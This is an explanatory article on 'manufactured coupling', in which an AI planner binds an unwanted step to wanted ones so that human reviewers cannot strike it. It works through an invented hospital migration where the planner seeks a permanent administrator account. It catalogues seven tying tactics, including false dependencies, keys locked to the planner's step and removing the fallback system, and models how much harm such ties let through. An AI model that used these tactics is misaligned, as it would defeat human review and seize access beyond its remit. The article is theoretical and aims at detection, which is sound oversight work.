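# Manufactured coupling: how an AI planner can make unwanted steps hard to reject

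## What is manufactured coupling?

Manufactured coupling, a topic in AI safety, is a feature of some plans that makes it hard for a reviewer to remove one step and keep the others. AI systems now write multi-step plans for software projects, research or office work, and a person often decides whether to approve them. The obvious remedy for an unwanted step is to delete it, but this fails if the remaining steps depend on it or the reviewer believes they do.

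Many ties between steps come from the task itself. For example, a builder cannot put up the roof before the walls. A tie is manufactured when the task does not require it and the plan includes it because it makes a step harder to remove. So far this concern is theoretical. It comes from reasoning about plans and reviewers, and there appears to be little or no evidence that an AI system has made such a tie on purpose.

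### Who plans and who decides

The problem arises in a setting that Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, calls the open agency model. Drexler proposed it as an alternative to a single powerful agent that plans in private and then acts. In an open agency, generative models (systems that produce varied outputs from a prompt, as chatbots do) write several different proposals. Other systems criticise and compare these, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in bounded pieces, each with its own schedule and budget. In *Role Architectures*, a companion essay, Drexler writes that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain the options.

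The essay also recommends limiting the stakes of any single proposal and using plans that people carry out in steps and can revise along the way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later restatement, concludes from this that the old worry about an AI system resisting correction does not arise, because people can discard proposals, provided that the plans allow for their own revision.

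Manufactured coupling casts doubt on that conclusion. Discarding a whole proposal is easy if there are good rivals to it, but discarding part of one is easy only if the parts can be separated. The model also doesn't guarantee that the critics differ from the system they criticise. As Drexler points out, it describes roles, and very capable AI models could fill any or all of them.

The planner is the AI system that writes the plan, and the reviewer is the person or body that may accept or reject all or part of it. How much a reviewer can do varies by product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts AI agents by the role they leave to the user. A "collaborator" can change, delete or add steps directly. A "consultant" tells the agent what to change, and the agent rewrites the plan. An "approver" sees the plan but only signs off on particular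 actions, with some risk of rubber-stamping. The essay doesn't settle what an agent should do when one requested change sets off a cascade of others, which happens because steps depend on each other.

In a partial rejection, a reviewer strikes out some steps of a plan and approves the others. The approved steps are the remainder. A reviewer who rejects the whole plan gets the fallback, which is usually the situation they were already in.

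Without partial rejection, the reviewer can only compare the whole plan with the fallback, so a bad step gets through whenever the rest of the plan outweighs it. If the reviewer can reject individual steps, each one has to be worth having on its own. The reviewer does not need to know why a step is there. For example, a hospital manager who cannot tell whether a request for access is malicious or careless can refuse it and still get the new computer system.

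### The hospital example

Suppose that a hospital wants to move its appointments to a new system and asks an AI planner how to do it. The plan has five steps:

1. Copy the records.
2. Build the new database.
3. Check the copy.
4. Switch patients over.
5. Give the planner a permanent administrator account.

The hospital wants steps 1 to 4. It does not want step 5, because a permanent administrator account would let the planner read and change the system long after the move. The fallback is the old appointment system.

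One step depends on another if it cannot succeed unless someone has carried out the other. This plan has two genuine dependencies of this kind. Step 3 needs step 1 because nobody can check a copy that does not exist, and step 4 needs step 2 because patients cannot move to a database that nobody has built. Any sensible plan for the job would contain both. Coupling is the extent to which the parts of a plan depend on one another, and the work itself requires some of it.

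No other step in the list depends on step 5, so the hospital can remove it without losing anything. There are many ways to change that, two of them basic.

In the first, the planner writes in the plan that step 4 requires step 5 because only an administrator can switch patients over. This is false, since someone in the hospital's IT department could make the switch from a staff account. Such a dependency is declared-only, meaning that the plan asserts it but it does not hold. The rest of the plan would still work if the hospital struck step 5, so the claim protects the account only while the hospital believes it.

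In the second, the planner changes the design. Step 2 now produces a database locked with a digital key, and only step 5, which sets up the planner's account, creates that key. Step 4 now really does require step 5, so the account has to be set up before the switch, even though it comes later on the list. A hospital that strikes step 5 is left with a database no one can open, and it keeps using the old system after paying for three steps of work. This is a built dependency, meaning that it holds in the plan as written but another reasonable plan would avoid it. Here, step 2 could create the key and give it to the IT department.

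So the sentence "step 4 requires step 5" can be false in one plan and true in another, and a reviewer who has only the text may be unable to tell which. Drexler's remark that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection is sensible but doesn't help much here, because a stated dependency is itself an explanation and can be clear, detailed and wrong. If the planner only declared the dependency, it is enough to test whether step 4 runs without step 5. If the planner built the dependency into the plan, that test only confirms what the planner wrote, and the hospital has to ask why step 2 works the way it does.

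### Two conditions

Coupling is manufactured if a comparable plan without the tie exists and the tie is there because of its effect on the reviewer.

People can test the first condition by trying to write a comparable plan, meaning one that reaches the same goal at about the same cost, time and risk. The hospital's engineers could draft a version in which the IT department holds the key and try it on dummy records. If it works, they have shown that a comparable plan exists. If they can't find such a plan, they have learned less, because somebody else might still find one. Even honest engineers could disagree about whether two plans are comparable, for example if the staff-held key added a month to the move.

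The second condition concerns the cause of the tie, which can differ even between two plans with identical wording. An untrue or unnecessary dependency may come from a mistake or from habit, as the table shows for the hospital.

| | Error or habit | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared-only** | Most migration guides use an administrator account, so the planner wrongly lists one as a requirement. | The planner lists the account as a requirement because reviewers who read this leave step 5 alone. |
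| **Built** | The planner copies a common template in which the account set-up creates the key. | The planner puts the key in step 5 because reviewers then cannot afford to strike it. |

A reviewer sees the same plan in both columns. Research on persuasion has a similar problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined language models trained to change people's beliefs and found that fabrication can come from either deception or hallucination, in which a model produces false statements without any aim to mislead. A reader can't tell which of the two produced a false statement from the statement alone.

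That is why the second condition usually has to be inferred, preferably from many plans, since one is rarely enough. If ties to the account appeared when reviewers could strike single steps and disappeared when they could not, the ties' effect on the reviewer would be a likely cause. A hospital that only wants its appointments moved doesn't need to settle this question, since the first condition already gives it good reason to ask for the untied plan. The second condition matters more to people deciding whether to trust the planner with the next job.

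A tie can be in a plan "because of its effect" without the planner having intended anything. The wording follows an analysis of function that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. As *Functional explanation* sets it out, the function of a thing is F if the thing is there because it does F, and F is a result of its being there. *Function and Teleology* illustrates this kind of account with windscreen wipers, which manufacturers fit because they clear water, and with the heart, which nobody designed but natural selection favoured because it pumps blood. Similarly, a tie would be manufactured coupling whether it was in the plan because the planner worked out what a reviewer would do or because training favoured plans with ties that reviewers left alone.

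Showing intent would take more evidence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an AI agent's intention by the reasons for its choices. To intend an outcome, the agent must be able to influence it, and the outcome must affect the agent's utility, meaning whatever it is trying to maximise. The paper acknowledges that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious, so a definition of manufactured coupling that depended on intent would be contentious too.

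### How coupling could arise without intent

This section presents an argument rather than a finding, since no experiment described here trained a planner on partial rejections. It starts from the fact that developers already train AI systems on whether people accept their output. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study a method that penalises a writing or coding assistant according to how much the user edits its text. The penalty is zero only if the user changes nothing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training a code-completion model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

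When the same idea is applied to plans, a struck step counts against the planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital approves 90 of every 100 plans that contain only steps 1 to 4. If the planner adds the administrator account as a separate fifth step, the hospital approves 20 of 100 plans whole and strikes the account from the other 80. If the planner ties the account to step 4, the hospital approves 60 of 100 plans whole and rejects the other 40. If training gives one point for a plan approved whole and nothing otherwise, 100 plans with the account tied to step 4 earn 60 points, while 100 plans with it as a separate step earn 20.

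But the plan with no account scores 90. This weakens the simple version of the argument, because rewarding approval mostly teaches a planner to leave out what reviewers dislike, as the developers hoped. Coupling also requires some pressure in favour of the account. For instance, later jobs might go faster with administrator access, and training might reward the speed. If it adds *b* points for each plan in which the hospital grants the account, the tied plans score 60 × (1 + *b*), which passes 90 once *b* is above 0.5. The loose plans score 20 × (1 + *b*) and need *b* above 3.5. When *b* is between 0.5 and 3.5, training would favour asking for the account only in the form that is hard to refuse, even if no one planned it.

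The second pressure could also arise by accident, if an unwanted step tends to appear in the model's better plans. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They then put it through ordinary preference training, in which a judge compares whole answers and picks the better one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%, although the judge did not favour the word itself. The word did not spread when answers with and without it were about equally good. Because the judge chooses between whole answers, training also rewards whatever tends to accompany quality. An administrator account that tended to appear in the most competent migration plans could become more common in the same way. However, the experiment used answers rather than plans, and the researchers created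 the link between the word and quality themselves. They leave open whether such links arise in normal training.

Developers know that training on users' reactions can produce unintended habits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a coding agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. They noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. They also expect agents to work on longer tasks, where users will judge the complete outcome instead of a single edit. That feedback would be closer to the whole-plan approval that the argument depends on.

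The pressure towards coupling depends on what the training measures, so coupling is not inevitable. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler separates advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if the client accepts it*. If the hospital adopts a plan with probability *p*, and the outcome is worth *V* with the plan and *V*₀ with the fallback, the first kind of training maximises *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀. This rises with *p* whenever the plan beats the fallback, so making such a plan harder to refuse raises its score. The second kind maximises *V* alone, so a tie that only raises the chance of adoption does not improve the score. However, a training score that overvalues the administrator account would still favour asking for it.

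Drexler doubts that developers will reliably choose the second kind. Where developers compete for users, the most popular systems may be those that optimise advice for appeal rather than value. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) extends the point to AI development in general, where selection favours systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want. If a hospital approves all five steps because it cannot do without the first four, a training process that counts approvals will count the fifth as wanted too.

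## How can a planner tie an unwanted step to wanted ones?

The locked database and the false claim about the switch are the two basic ways to keep the administrator account in the plan, but a planner has others. This section distinguishes seven forms because removing the account causes a different problem in each, and the signs to look for also differ. The list is theoretical and applies ideas from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, to the invented hospital plan. The comparisons with project scheduling show only that people write similar ties between steps, often without meaning to.

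### Causal links

Planning researchers describe a step by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before anyone can carry it out, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. An ordering constraint requires one step to come before another. A partial-order plan fixes only some of the order and leaves the rest to whoever carries it out.

A causal link joins two steps through a condition: step A produces condition *p*, which step B needs. Muise (2014), in *Exploiting Relevance to Improve Robustness and Flexibility in Plan Generation and Execution*, notes that causal links often serve as the justification for ordering constraints. Muise also adds two imaginary steps to every plan. One comes at the start and supplies everything that is already true, and the other comes at the end and needs everything that the goal requires. Leaving out what the start supplies,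 the hospital's plan has four links:

| Produced by | Condition | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records | A copy exists | 3. Check the copy |
| 2. Build the new database | The database exists | 4. Switch patients over |
| 3. Check the copy | The hospital knows the copy is accurate | The goal |
| 4. Switch patients over | Patients use the new system | The goal |

Step 5 does not appear. It lets the planner administer the database, but neither the goal nor any other step needs that effect.

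A partial-order plan works if every precondition has a causal link that supplies it and no other step can undo the condition before the step that needs it. So striking a step breaks the rest of the plan only if that step was supplying something that an approved step or the goal needs and that nothing else can supply. Striking step 5 leaves all four links in place.

Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* that several steps may produce the same condition, and the plan then assigns one of them to the step that needs it. So a causal link records which supplier the plan uses, but another step might supply the condition just as well.

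### Plan rationale

If a plan lists only steps and their order, the reviewer has to guess how the steps depend on each other. Plan rationale is a record of why each step is there. Polyak and Tate, in *Rationale in Planning*, trace the practice back to early AI planners. Tate's planner Nonlin, for example, recorded each condition along with the step that needed it and the step that supplied it. An entry might show which step needs scaffolding to be up and which earlier step puts it up.

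A planner can also record the steps and further decisions that follow from each decision. An early system by Hayes did this for a robot that had to push two boxes together in a building with several rooms. If the robot found a door locked, the system could look up the decision to use that door, discard whatever had followed from it and keep the rest of the plan. If the hospital withdrew the decision to lock the database with a key, it could use such a record to see that it should also drop the key but keep the copying and checking.

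Polyak and Tate suggest borrowing a fuller format from engineering design, in which designers write down each question, the options they considered and the reasons for and against each one. For the locked database, the question is who should hold the key, and the options should include "the IT department". The planner could get this record wrong too, but the record turns "step 4 needs step 5" into a specific claim that someone can check.

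### A dependency with no causal link

The simplest form is the declared-only dependency. Step 5 supplies nothing that step 4 lacks, so nothing breaks if the hospital strikes the account.

A vague claim, such as "the account supports a safe switch", is hard to refute because it names no condition. The planner can also claim more precisely that step 4 needs someone with permission to make the switch and that step 5 supplies that permission. This looks like a real causal link. Step 4 does need someone with permission, but the hospital's IT staff already have it.

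One sign of a manufactured dependency between two steps is that the condition supposed to link them is missing or already holds. A reviewer can ask what step 5 produces that step 4 uses, and what else could supply it.

Honest planners also tie tasks together by mistake. *Ethics in scheduling*, a Project Management Institute paper, says the complexity of many projects and of scheduling software makes such errors virtually certain. It recommends a quick audit before distributing a schedule.

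### An order stricter than the links require

Suppose the planner moves the account to the top of the list and requires it to be ready before anyone copies a record. In the basic model that Islam and colleagues describe, there are only three possible reasons for putting one step before another:

- The earlier step produces something that the later one needs. The hospital has to copy the records before it can check the copy.
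- The earlier step needs something that the later one destroys. The hospital has to copy the old records before it deletes them.
- The earlier step would destroy something that the later one produces for use afterwards. Technicians have to wipe the new server before they build the database on it.

None of these is a reason to set up the account before copying the records. Removing step 5 also removes the constraint, so striking the account does no harm in principle. In practice, software that starts each task when the previous one is complete might keep waiting for the account until someone removes the link. The order also puts pressure on the hospital while it is still discussing the account, because copying cannot start until it decides.

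Smith and Peot, two planning researchers, describe an innocent case in a machine shop. Shaping an object undoes any drilling, so workers should shape it first. A planner could automatically put all shaping before all drilling. That would work, but it is stricter than necessary when there are two objects, because workers only need to shape each one before drilling it. Project managers also put some steps in a particular order only because it is good practice.

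The trace this leaves is an "A before B" that nobody can justify with one of the three reasons. Fixed dates can hide it. If the plan schedules the account for Monday and the copying for Tuesday, the account comes first without any stated link. *Best Practice 2* from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, requires schedulers to document a justification for each date constraint, since large numbers of them are typically a substitute for logic. Construction managers have long kept a list of scheduling "games" and defences against them, which CMAA's *Construction Scheduling Games Revisited* (2018) set out to update.

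### A shared intermediate product

The locked database is an example of this, because the key adds a real causal link from step 5 to step 4. Each additional use of the key strengthens the tie. If the program that checks the copy also needs the key, removing the account from the plan stops both steps 3 and 4.

Sharing a step between purposes is often sensible. Builders put up one scaffold for both the bricklayers and the painters, and in Smith and Peot's machine shop a drilling step can serve more than one purpose. A hospital might prefer to create all its keys and passwords in one step to keep track of them.

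A reviewer can look for a small product that several steps need and that comes from a step with a different main purpose. Polyak and Tate mention that when a step is used for one of its effects, planners can treat its other effects as side effects. For step 4, the key is the reason for step 5, and the permanent account is a side effect.

A planner can also tie steps together through a milestone. It might add one called "environment ready", which waits for steps 1, 2 and 5, and make steps 3 and 4 wait for that milestone. The checking and the switch would then have to wait for the account even if neither uses it. GAO already tells schedulers to examine points where many paths converge, although its concern is unrealistic timing.

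### Wanted and unwanted effects in one step

The planner can also merge step 5 into step 2. Step 2 becomes "Install the database and its administration tools", and the installer also creates the planner's account. The rest of the plan needs the database but not the account. However, the hospital can now reject the account only by rejecting the database, which would make step 4 fail.

An ordinary installer that creates an administrator account by default would look the same, and a new database does need an administrator. The sign of manufactured coupling is an effect that neither the goal nor any other step needs. A reviewer can see it only if the plan lists every effect of each step, and a short title rarely lists them all.

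GAO's scheduling advice helps here. It recommends breaking activities into smaller tasks, to show where they connect, and not attaching links to summary headings, because such links hide how the tasks underneath depend on each other. If a heading called "Set-up" covers both the database and the account, and step 4 depends on "Set-up", the reviewer can't tell which of the two the step needs. Once the planner lists them separately, the hospital can strike one of them.

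### Interleaved steps

Here the planner splits the work on the account into two steps and places them among the wanted ones. Step 5a, before the copying, closes the records to staff and opens them to a temporary planner account, which then carries out steps 1 and 3. Step 5b, after the check, reopens the records to staff and makes the planner's account permanent.

If the hospital removes only 5b, staff remain locked out of the records and cannot switch patients over. If it removes 5a as well, staff keep their access, but the copying has no account to run on. Both parts supply something the wanted steps need, so the hospital cannot remove 5b, with or without 5a, and still carry out all the wanted steps.

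Step 5b restores a condition that an earlier step removed. Mali and Kambhampati (1999), in *Alternative causal encodings*, call such a step a "white knight". Legitimate plans contain them too. For example, engineers may close records to editing during a copy so that nobody changes the originals partway through, then reopen them. The sign of manufactured coupling is a pair of steps in which one removes a condition and the other restores it but also does something unrelated. Reopening the records does not require a permanent account, so the hospital can ask the planner to split 5b and then reject the part that creates the account.

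Regrouping steps can show that a tie is unnecessary even when it has a causal reason. Islam and colleagues compared ways of loosening 3,345 plans from 46 benchmark domains. After they removed orderings without a causal justification, an average of 24.7% of the pairs of steps in a plan had no fixed order. Grouping related steps into blocks that other blocks could not interrupt then raised the figure to 33.9%. Some causally justified orderings had therefore been necessary only because of how the plan arranged its steps.

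The benchmark problems have no reviewer to influence, so this kind of false necessity can arise innocently. The hospital could do the equivalent by asking whether all the work on the account could go into one block at the end, with staff accounts used for the copying and checking. If so, it could remove the whole block.

### A clause that cancels the rest

The planner could leave the steps as they are and add a sentence: "If the hospital rejects any step, the whole plan is void." Some laws and contracts contain similar clauses. The copying, the database and the switch would all still work without step 5, so the sentence has an effect only if it is enforced. If the software that runs the plan starts only when all five steps are approved, rejecting step 5 blocks the other four. Otherwise the hospital can ignore the sentence and go ahead with the other four.

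In terms of causal links, the clause makes the hospital's approval of step 5 an extra precondition for every other step. That precondition is the trace, because it concerns the reviewer's decision, whereas ordinary preconditions concern what the plan works on, such as the records and the database.

Some cancelling clauses are useful. "Do not switch patients over unless the copy has passed its check" stops one step when another is missing, and the hospital should keep it because it protects patients from bad records. A planner might also honestly include an all-or-nothing clause if somebody had tested the five steps only as a set, but it should be able to explain what might go wrong with the other four if the hospital rejected one.

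### An early step that removes the fallback

A planner can also make refusal harder without tying anything to step 5. Suppose step 1 now moves the records out of the old appointment system instead of copying them. A hospital that reviews the whole plan before work starts can change step 1. If it approves one step at a time, it may have no old system to return to by the time it considers the account.

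Striking step 5 still breaks nothing by itself. But if the planner has also locked the database, a refusal now leaves the hospital with no appointment system, when before it would have kept the old one. Muise uses the term "dead end" for a state from which no plan can reach the goal. The hospital would be in one if it wanted a working system without the planner's account and had no other way to recover the records or open the database.

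The usual test of whether a plan works does not catch this problem. It checks only the conditions that some step or the goal needs, and the hospital's goal does not include keeping the old system working. The hospital could require the old system to keep working until patients have switched. Moving the records early would then violate that requirement.

There can be good reasons to shut down an old system early, such as an expiring licence or the cost of running two systems. Early shutdown appears in a plan as a step that deletes, cancels or moves something before its replacement works. Reviewers should be careful with words like "migrate", which can mean either copying records or moving them.

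### Comparing the forms

A planner can combine several of these forms, as the last example does. In the table, the plan counts as broken if an approved step can no longer succeed once step 5 is removed. The last column shows whether a careful reader could find the tie in the text, which is easier than working out whether the task requires the tie.

| Form | Does striking step 5 break the plan? | Does the text alone reveal the tie? |
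|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no causal link | No | Yes, but it may not show that the claim is false |
| Order stricter than the links require | No, though software may stall | Usually, unless fixed dates hide it |
| Shared intermediate product | Yes, step 4 has no key | Only if the plan lists what each step produces and needs |
| Wanted and unwanted effects in one step | Yes, the database goes too | Only if the plan lists all the effects |
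| Interleaved steps | Yes, whether the hospital strikes 5b or both parts | Rarely, because the reader has to follow conditions across several steps |
| Clause that cancels the rest | Only if someone enforces it | Yes |
| Early step that removes the fallback | No, but it makes other breaks more costly | Often, unless the wording is ambiguous |

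## What does the planner gain by it?

When a planner ties an unwanted step to wanted ones, one measure of its gain is the most harm the reviewer will accept to keep the rest of the plan. That amount depends on how good the plan is, what alternatives the reviewer has, and how strongly they believe the steps can't be separated.

The answer comes mostly from theory, namely a small model of the hospital's choice and older models of votes in which one person controls the proposals. Some evidence about people comes from laboratory elections and from committees that researchers simulated with real survey answers. None of this work measured AI systems.

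### A plan that the hospital cannot split

Suppose that the steps the hospital wants are worth *W* to it, the administrator account does harm *h*, and the fallback, which is the old appointment system, is worth *R*. If the hospital can strike the account by itself, it does so whenever *h* is above zero and keeps the full *W*. If it can't, it has to choose between the whole plan, worth *W* − *h*, and the fallback. It approves the plan when

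*W* − *h* ≥ *R*

With *W* = 100 and *R* = 0, the hospital approves any plan in which the account does up to 100 of harm. If the harm is 99, the hospital ends up only 1 better off than with the old system.

The limit, *W* − *R*, is the whole benefit of the wanted steps, so a better plan can include more harm. If the planner improves the new system until it is worth 150, the hospital will accept another 50 of harm. The limit also doesn't depend on how much the account is worth to the planner, so a planner that gains very little from the account may still tie it to the switch, even if the hospital loses a great deal.

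### When the hospital doubts the tie

So far the hospital has known that it cannot split the plan. Usually it has only the planner's word that step 4 requires step 5. Suppose it thinks this is true with probability *p*. If it strikes the account and the dependency is false, it keeps *W*. If the dependency is real, the hospital is left with a broken remainder worth *B*. On average, striking the account is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pB*, and approving the whole plan is worth *W* − *h*. Striking is therefore better when

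*h* > *p*(*W* − *B*)

The table gives the harm that the hospital will accept before it strikes the account, again with *W* = 100 and *R* = 0.

| | Remainder no worse than the fallback (*B* = 0) | Damaging remainder (*B* = −50) |
|---|---|---|
| ***p* = 0.3** | 30 | 45 |
| ***p* = 0.05** | 5 | 7.5 |

In the right-hand column, a failed strike leaves the hospital worse off than before it started. Staff might be locked out of the records halfway through the move, for example. The hospital is no more likely to be wrong than in the left-hand column, but being wrong does more damage, so the same claim can protect a step that does 50% more harm. Because the hospital can always reject the whole plan, it will never knowingly accept more harm than *W* − *R*, which is 100 here.

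A declared-only dependency can work because the hospital acts on its own estimate of the chance of damage, even though the real chance is zero. At *p* = 0.3, it accepts up to 30 of harm to avoid that damage. A dependency audit might cut *p* to 0.05, which would reduce this limit to 5.

A good record makes a planner's false claims more effective. If 95 of every 100 dependencies a planner states are genuine and the hospital can't tell which, the hospital might reasonably start from *p* = 0.95. With *B* = 0, the false ones would then protect steps that do up to 95 of harm. A careful hospital would use a lower figure for steps it already has reason to dislike.

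The hospital might also learn something from the plan itself. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, analysed votes in which only the proposer knows what will happen if the proposal fails. Voters can then learn about the consequences of refusing from the proposal, and the proposer has to allow for this when choosing what to propose. Similarly, a hospital might lower its *p* if it sees that the plan is oddly tied to a step it was bound to dislike, so a planner that overdoes the coupling could lose some of the protection.

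### The fallback and the rival plan

The result that harm can rise as the fallback gets worse has a close precedent in political economy. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum on local spending. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, they get a fallback set by law, such as last year's budget or no money at all. The setter wants the largest budget that a majority will approve. Romer and Rosenthal showed that the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get.

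One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. According to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the state of the old one. But when the department makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, voters will approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a budget that every one of them would prefer to cut.

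The hospital is in the same position. If its old system is failing and *R* drops to −40, it will accept up to 140 of harm. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the setter could not change the fallback. A planner sometimes can, for instance by moving the records out of the old system in step 1, which would give it more power than their setter has.

Reviewers can also weaken their own fallback. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, the US Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which were meant to cut waste by regularly making agencies justify their programmes from nothing. Romer and Rosenthal warned that these reviews could raise spending on programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, because refusing an agency's proposal would mean losing the programme altogether. A hospital runs a similar risk if it sets a date for switching off its old system to force itself to decide.

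The setter's power also depends on nobody else making a proposal. Voters who dislike the budget cannot hold out for a better one if no one will offer it. Now suppose that an alternative planner has written a plan without the account, worth *A* to the hospital. The original plan passes only when

*W* − *h* ≥ max(*R*, *A*)

If *A* = 90, the hospital accepts at most 10 of harm, compared with 100 when it had no alternative. The second plan does not have to be as good as the first, and even one worth 50 would halve the maximum harm the hospital would accept. But the hospital must be able to carry it out, and obtaining such a plan is a separate problem. Any harm from the second plan's own unwanted steps also lowers *A*. If that plan were worth 90 but came with 30 of harm, *A* would be 60 and the original planner could impose up to 40.

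A rival plan adds little if the hospital already strongly doubts the tie. With *p* = 0.05 and *B* = 0, the hospital strikes any account whose harm exceeds 5, so the limit of 10 has no effect. The rival plan matters most for a built dependency, where the hospital can be certain that the tie is real and striking the account would not help.

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would remove all of their power. In the hospital model it doesn't, because the first planner can still win approval for harm equal to its lead over the second planner, *W* − *A*.

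### Bundled votes

The hospital has behaved like one person so far, but a board or committee may make the decision. Its members can then support the same bundle for different reasons. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, give an example with five voters and three issues, which all matter equally:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Vote on all three together |
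|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | For | For | For | Yes |
| Voter 2 | For | Against | For | Yes |
| Voter 3 | For | For | Against | Yes |
| Voter 4 | For | Against | Against | No |
| Voter 5 | Against | Against | Against | No |

The bundle passes three votes to two, although issues 2 and 3 would each have lost by the same margin if voted on separately.

Jones and colleagues tested how far a hostile bundler could go against the majority, using answers to a 2020 survey of American voters on 11 issues, such as immigration levels and a ban on assault-style weapons. They drew 1,000 simulated committees of 31 respondents (10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others). For each committee, they searched for the way of bundling the issues that went against the majority on the most issues.

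In all 1,000 committees, at least one bundling gave the minority its way on more issues than the majority. Under the worst bundling, the majority lost 7 or 8 of the 11 issues in most committees, and 10 in one.

In simulations with random preferences, Jones and colleagues found that random bundles did a little good on average, and that splitting a large bundle at random did more good. Bundling did harm when an opponent of the majority designed the bundles.

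The simulations made the bundler's job much easier by letting it know every member's opinion on every issue and by having members vote sincerely. The model also treats the issues as independent and equally important, which steps in a plan rarely are. Switching patients over is worthless without a database, and one permanent account could matter more than the other four steps together. In the committee that lost 10 issues, the bundler also won by getting popular measures voted down, whereas a planner with an unwanted step needs to get something approved. So the simulations are good evidence that majorities are vulnerable to bundling, but they don't show how often a step like the administrator account would get through.

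### A setter who can keep proposing

A committee may be in more danger if the planner can make a new proposal after each vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, proved that under some conditions the agenda setter gets their favourite policy whatever the starting point. This holds even when voters foresee everything the setter will do.

In one of their examples, three voters and a setter rank four policies, which can be called K, L, M and N:

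| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | K | L | M | N |
| Voter 1 | N | K | L | M |
| Voter 2 | L | M | N | K |
| Voter 3 | M | N | K | L |

The starting policy is N, and there are three rounds. In each round the setter proposes a replacement for the current policy, and a majority decides. The setter proposes M, then L, then K, and all three pass. It is easiest to see why by working backwards:

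- In round three, the policy is L. Voters 1 and 3 prefer K, so K passes.
- In round two, the policy is M. Voters know that if they keep M, the setter will replace it with L in the last round, and if they accept L, the setter will replace it with K. Voters 1 and 3 prefer ending at K to ending at L, so they accept L.
- In round one, the policy is N. If voters keep it, the setter will use the last two rounds to move them to M and then L. If they accept M, they will end at K. Voters 1 and 3 again prefer K.

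The voters end up with K, although all three prefer N, where they began. They can't keep N because voters 2 and 3 would both choose M over N when the setter offered it.

This requires more than one voter and a single setter who controls all the proposals and can choose each one after seeing the previous vote. The number of rounds must be limited, large enough and known to everyone. Finally, the choice must be "manipulable", meaning that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues show that without this last condition, the setter cannot get their favourite from some starting points.

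Manipulability is common when there is a lot to decide. In a standard model where people prefer policies closer to their own ideal, it almost always occurs if policies differ in three or more respects. Plans that differ in cost, speed and privacy might meet this condition. It also occurs if the setter can add transfers of money or local benefits, provided that no voter has a veto. A setter facing a simpler decision can therefore gain by bundling in another issue, even one already settled the way the setter wants.

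When transfers are available, a few rounds are enough. In an earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), Ali and colleagues show that if a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. For a committee of nine, that is at most three rounds under simple majority and at most nine if a proposal needs eight votes. The formula does not apply if every member has to agree, because then each member has a veto.

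The limit on rounds matters because voters protect each other if the setter can always reopen the decision. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, illustrate this with a setter and two voters who divide 10 units, starting from a split of 3 for the setter, 3 for the first voter and 4 for the second. In a single vote, the setter can take 7, leave the first voter with 3 and give the second nothing. The first voter loses nothing and accepts. But if the setter could reopen the split, the second voter would have nothing to lose and would let the setter take all 10. The first voter expects this and refuses any split that leaves the second with less than 3, so the setter gets only 4. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter without a natural deadline would benefit from inventing one.

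An AI planner that keeps revising its plan for a hospital board looks a lot like this setter, but only if the board considers nobody else's proposals. If members can propose another planner's plan, the theorem no longer applies.

### One reviewer or a committee

A single reviewer with consistent preferences cannot be led in this way to an outcome they consider worse than the starting point, because they accept each new proposal only if they think it at least as good as what they already have. The reviewer also has a veto. In the three-voter example, any one of the voters deciding alone would have refused to end at K.

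The same is true of bundles. Under Jones and colleagues' assumptions, one person who accepts a bundle must want more than half of what is in it, and one who rejects it must dislike more than half. With 11 equally important issues in bundles of odd size, that person can lose on at most 5, while most of the simulated committees could lose on 7 or 8. This protects the reviewer from ending up below the fallback, but the planner can still use up almost all of the plan's value.

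A single reviewer is safer still if the planner doesn't know what the reviewer will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines a proposer who is unsure of the preferences of the one person who holds a veto. When a veto is a serious risk, the proposer often does best to offer a full menu of options and let that person choose their favorite.

The hospital planner could face the same choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner gains 10 if the migration goes ahead and another 5 if it gets the account. It thinks the hospital is equally likely to put the harm at 60 or at 140. If the planner ties the account to the switch, the hospital approves only if it puts the harm at 60, so the planner gets 15 half the time, or 7.5 on average. If the planner leaves the account separate, the hospital strikes it and the planner gets 10 for certain. Tying the account would be better for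 the planner only if it were more confident that the hospital would accept it.

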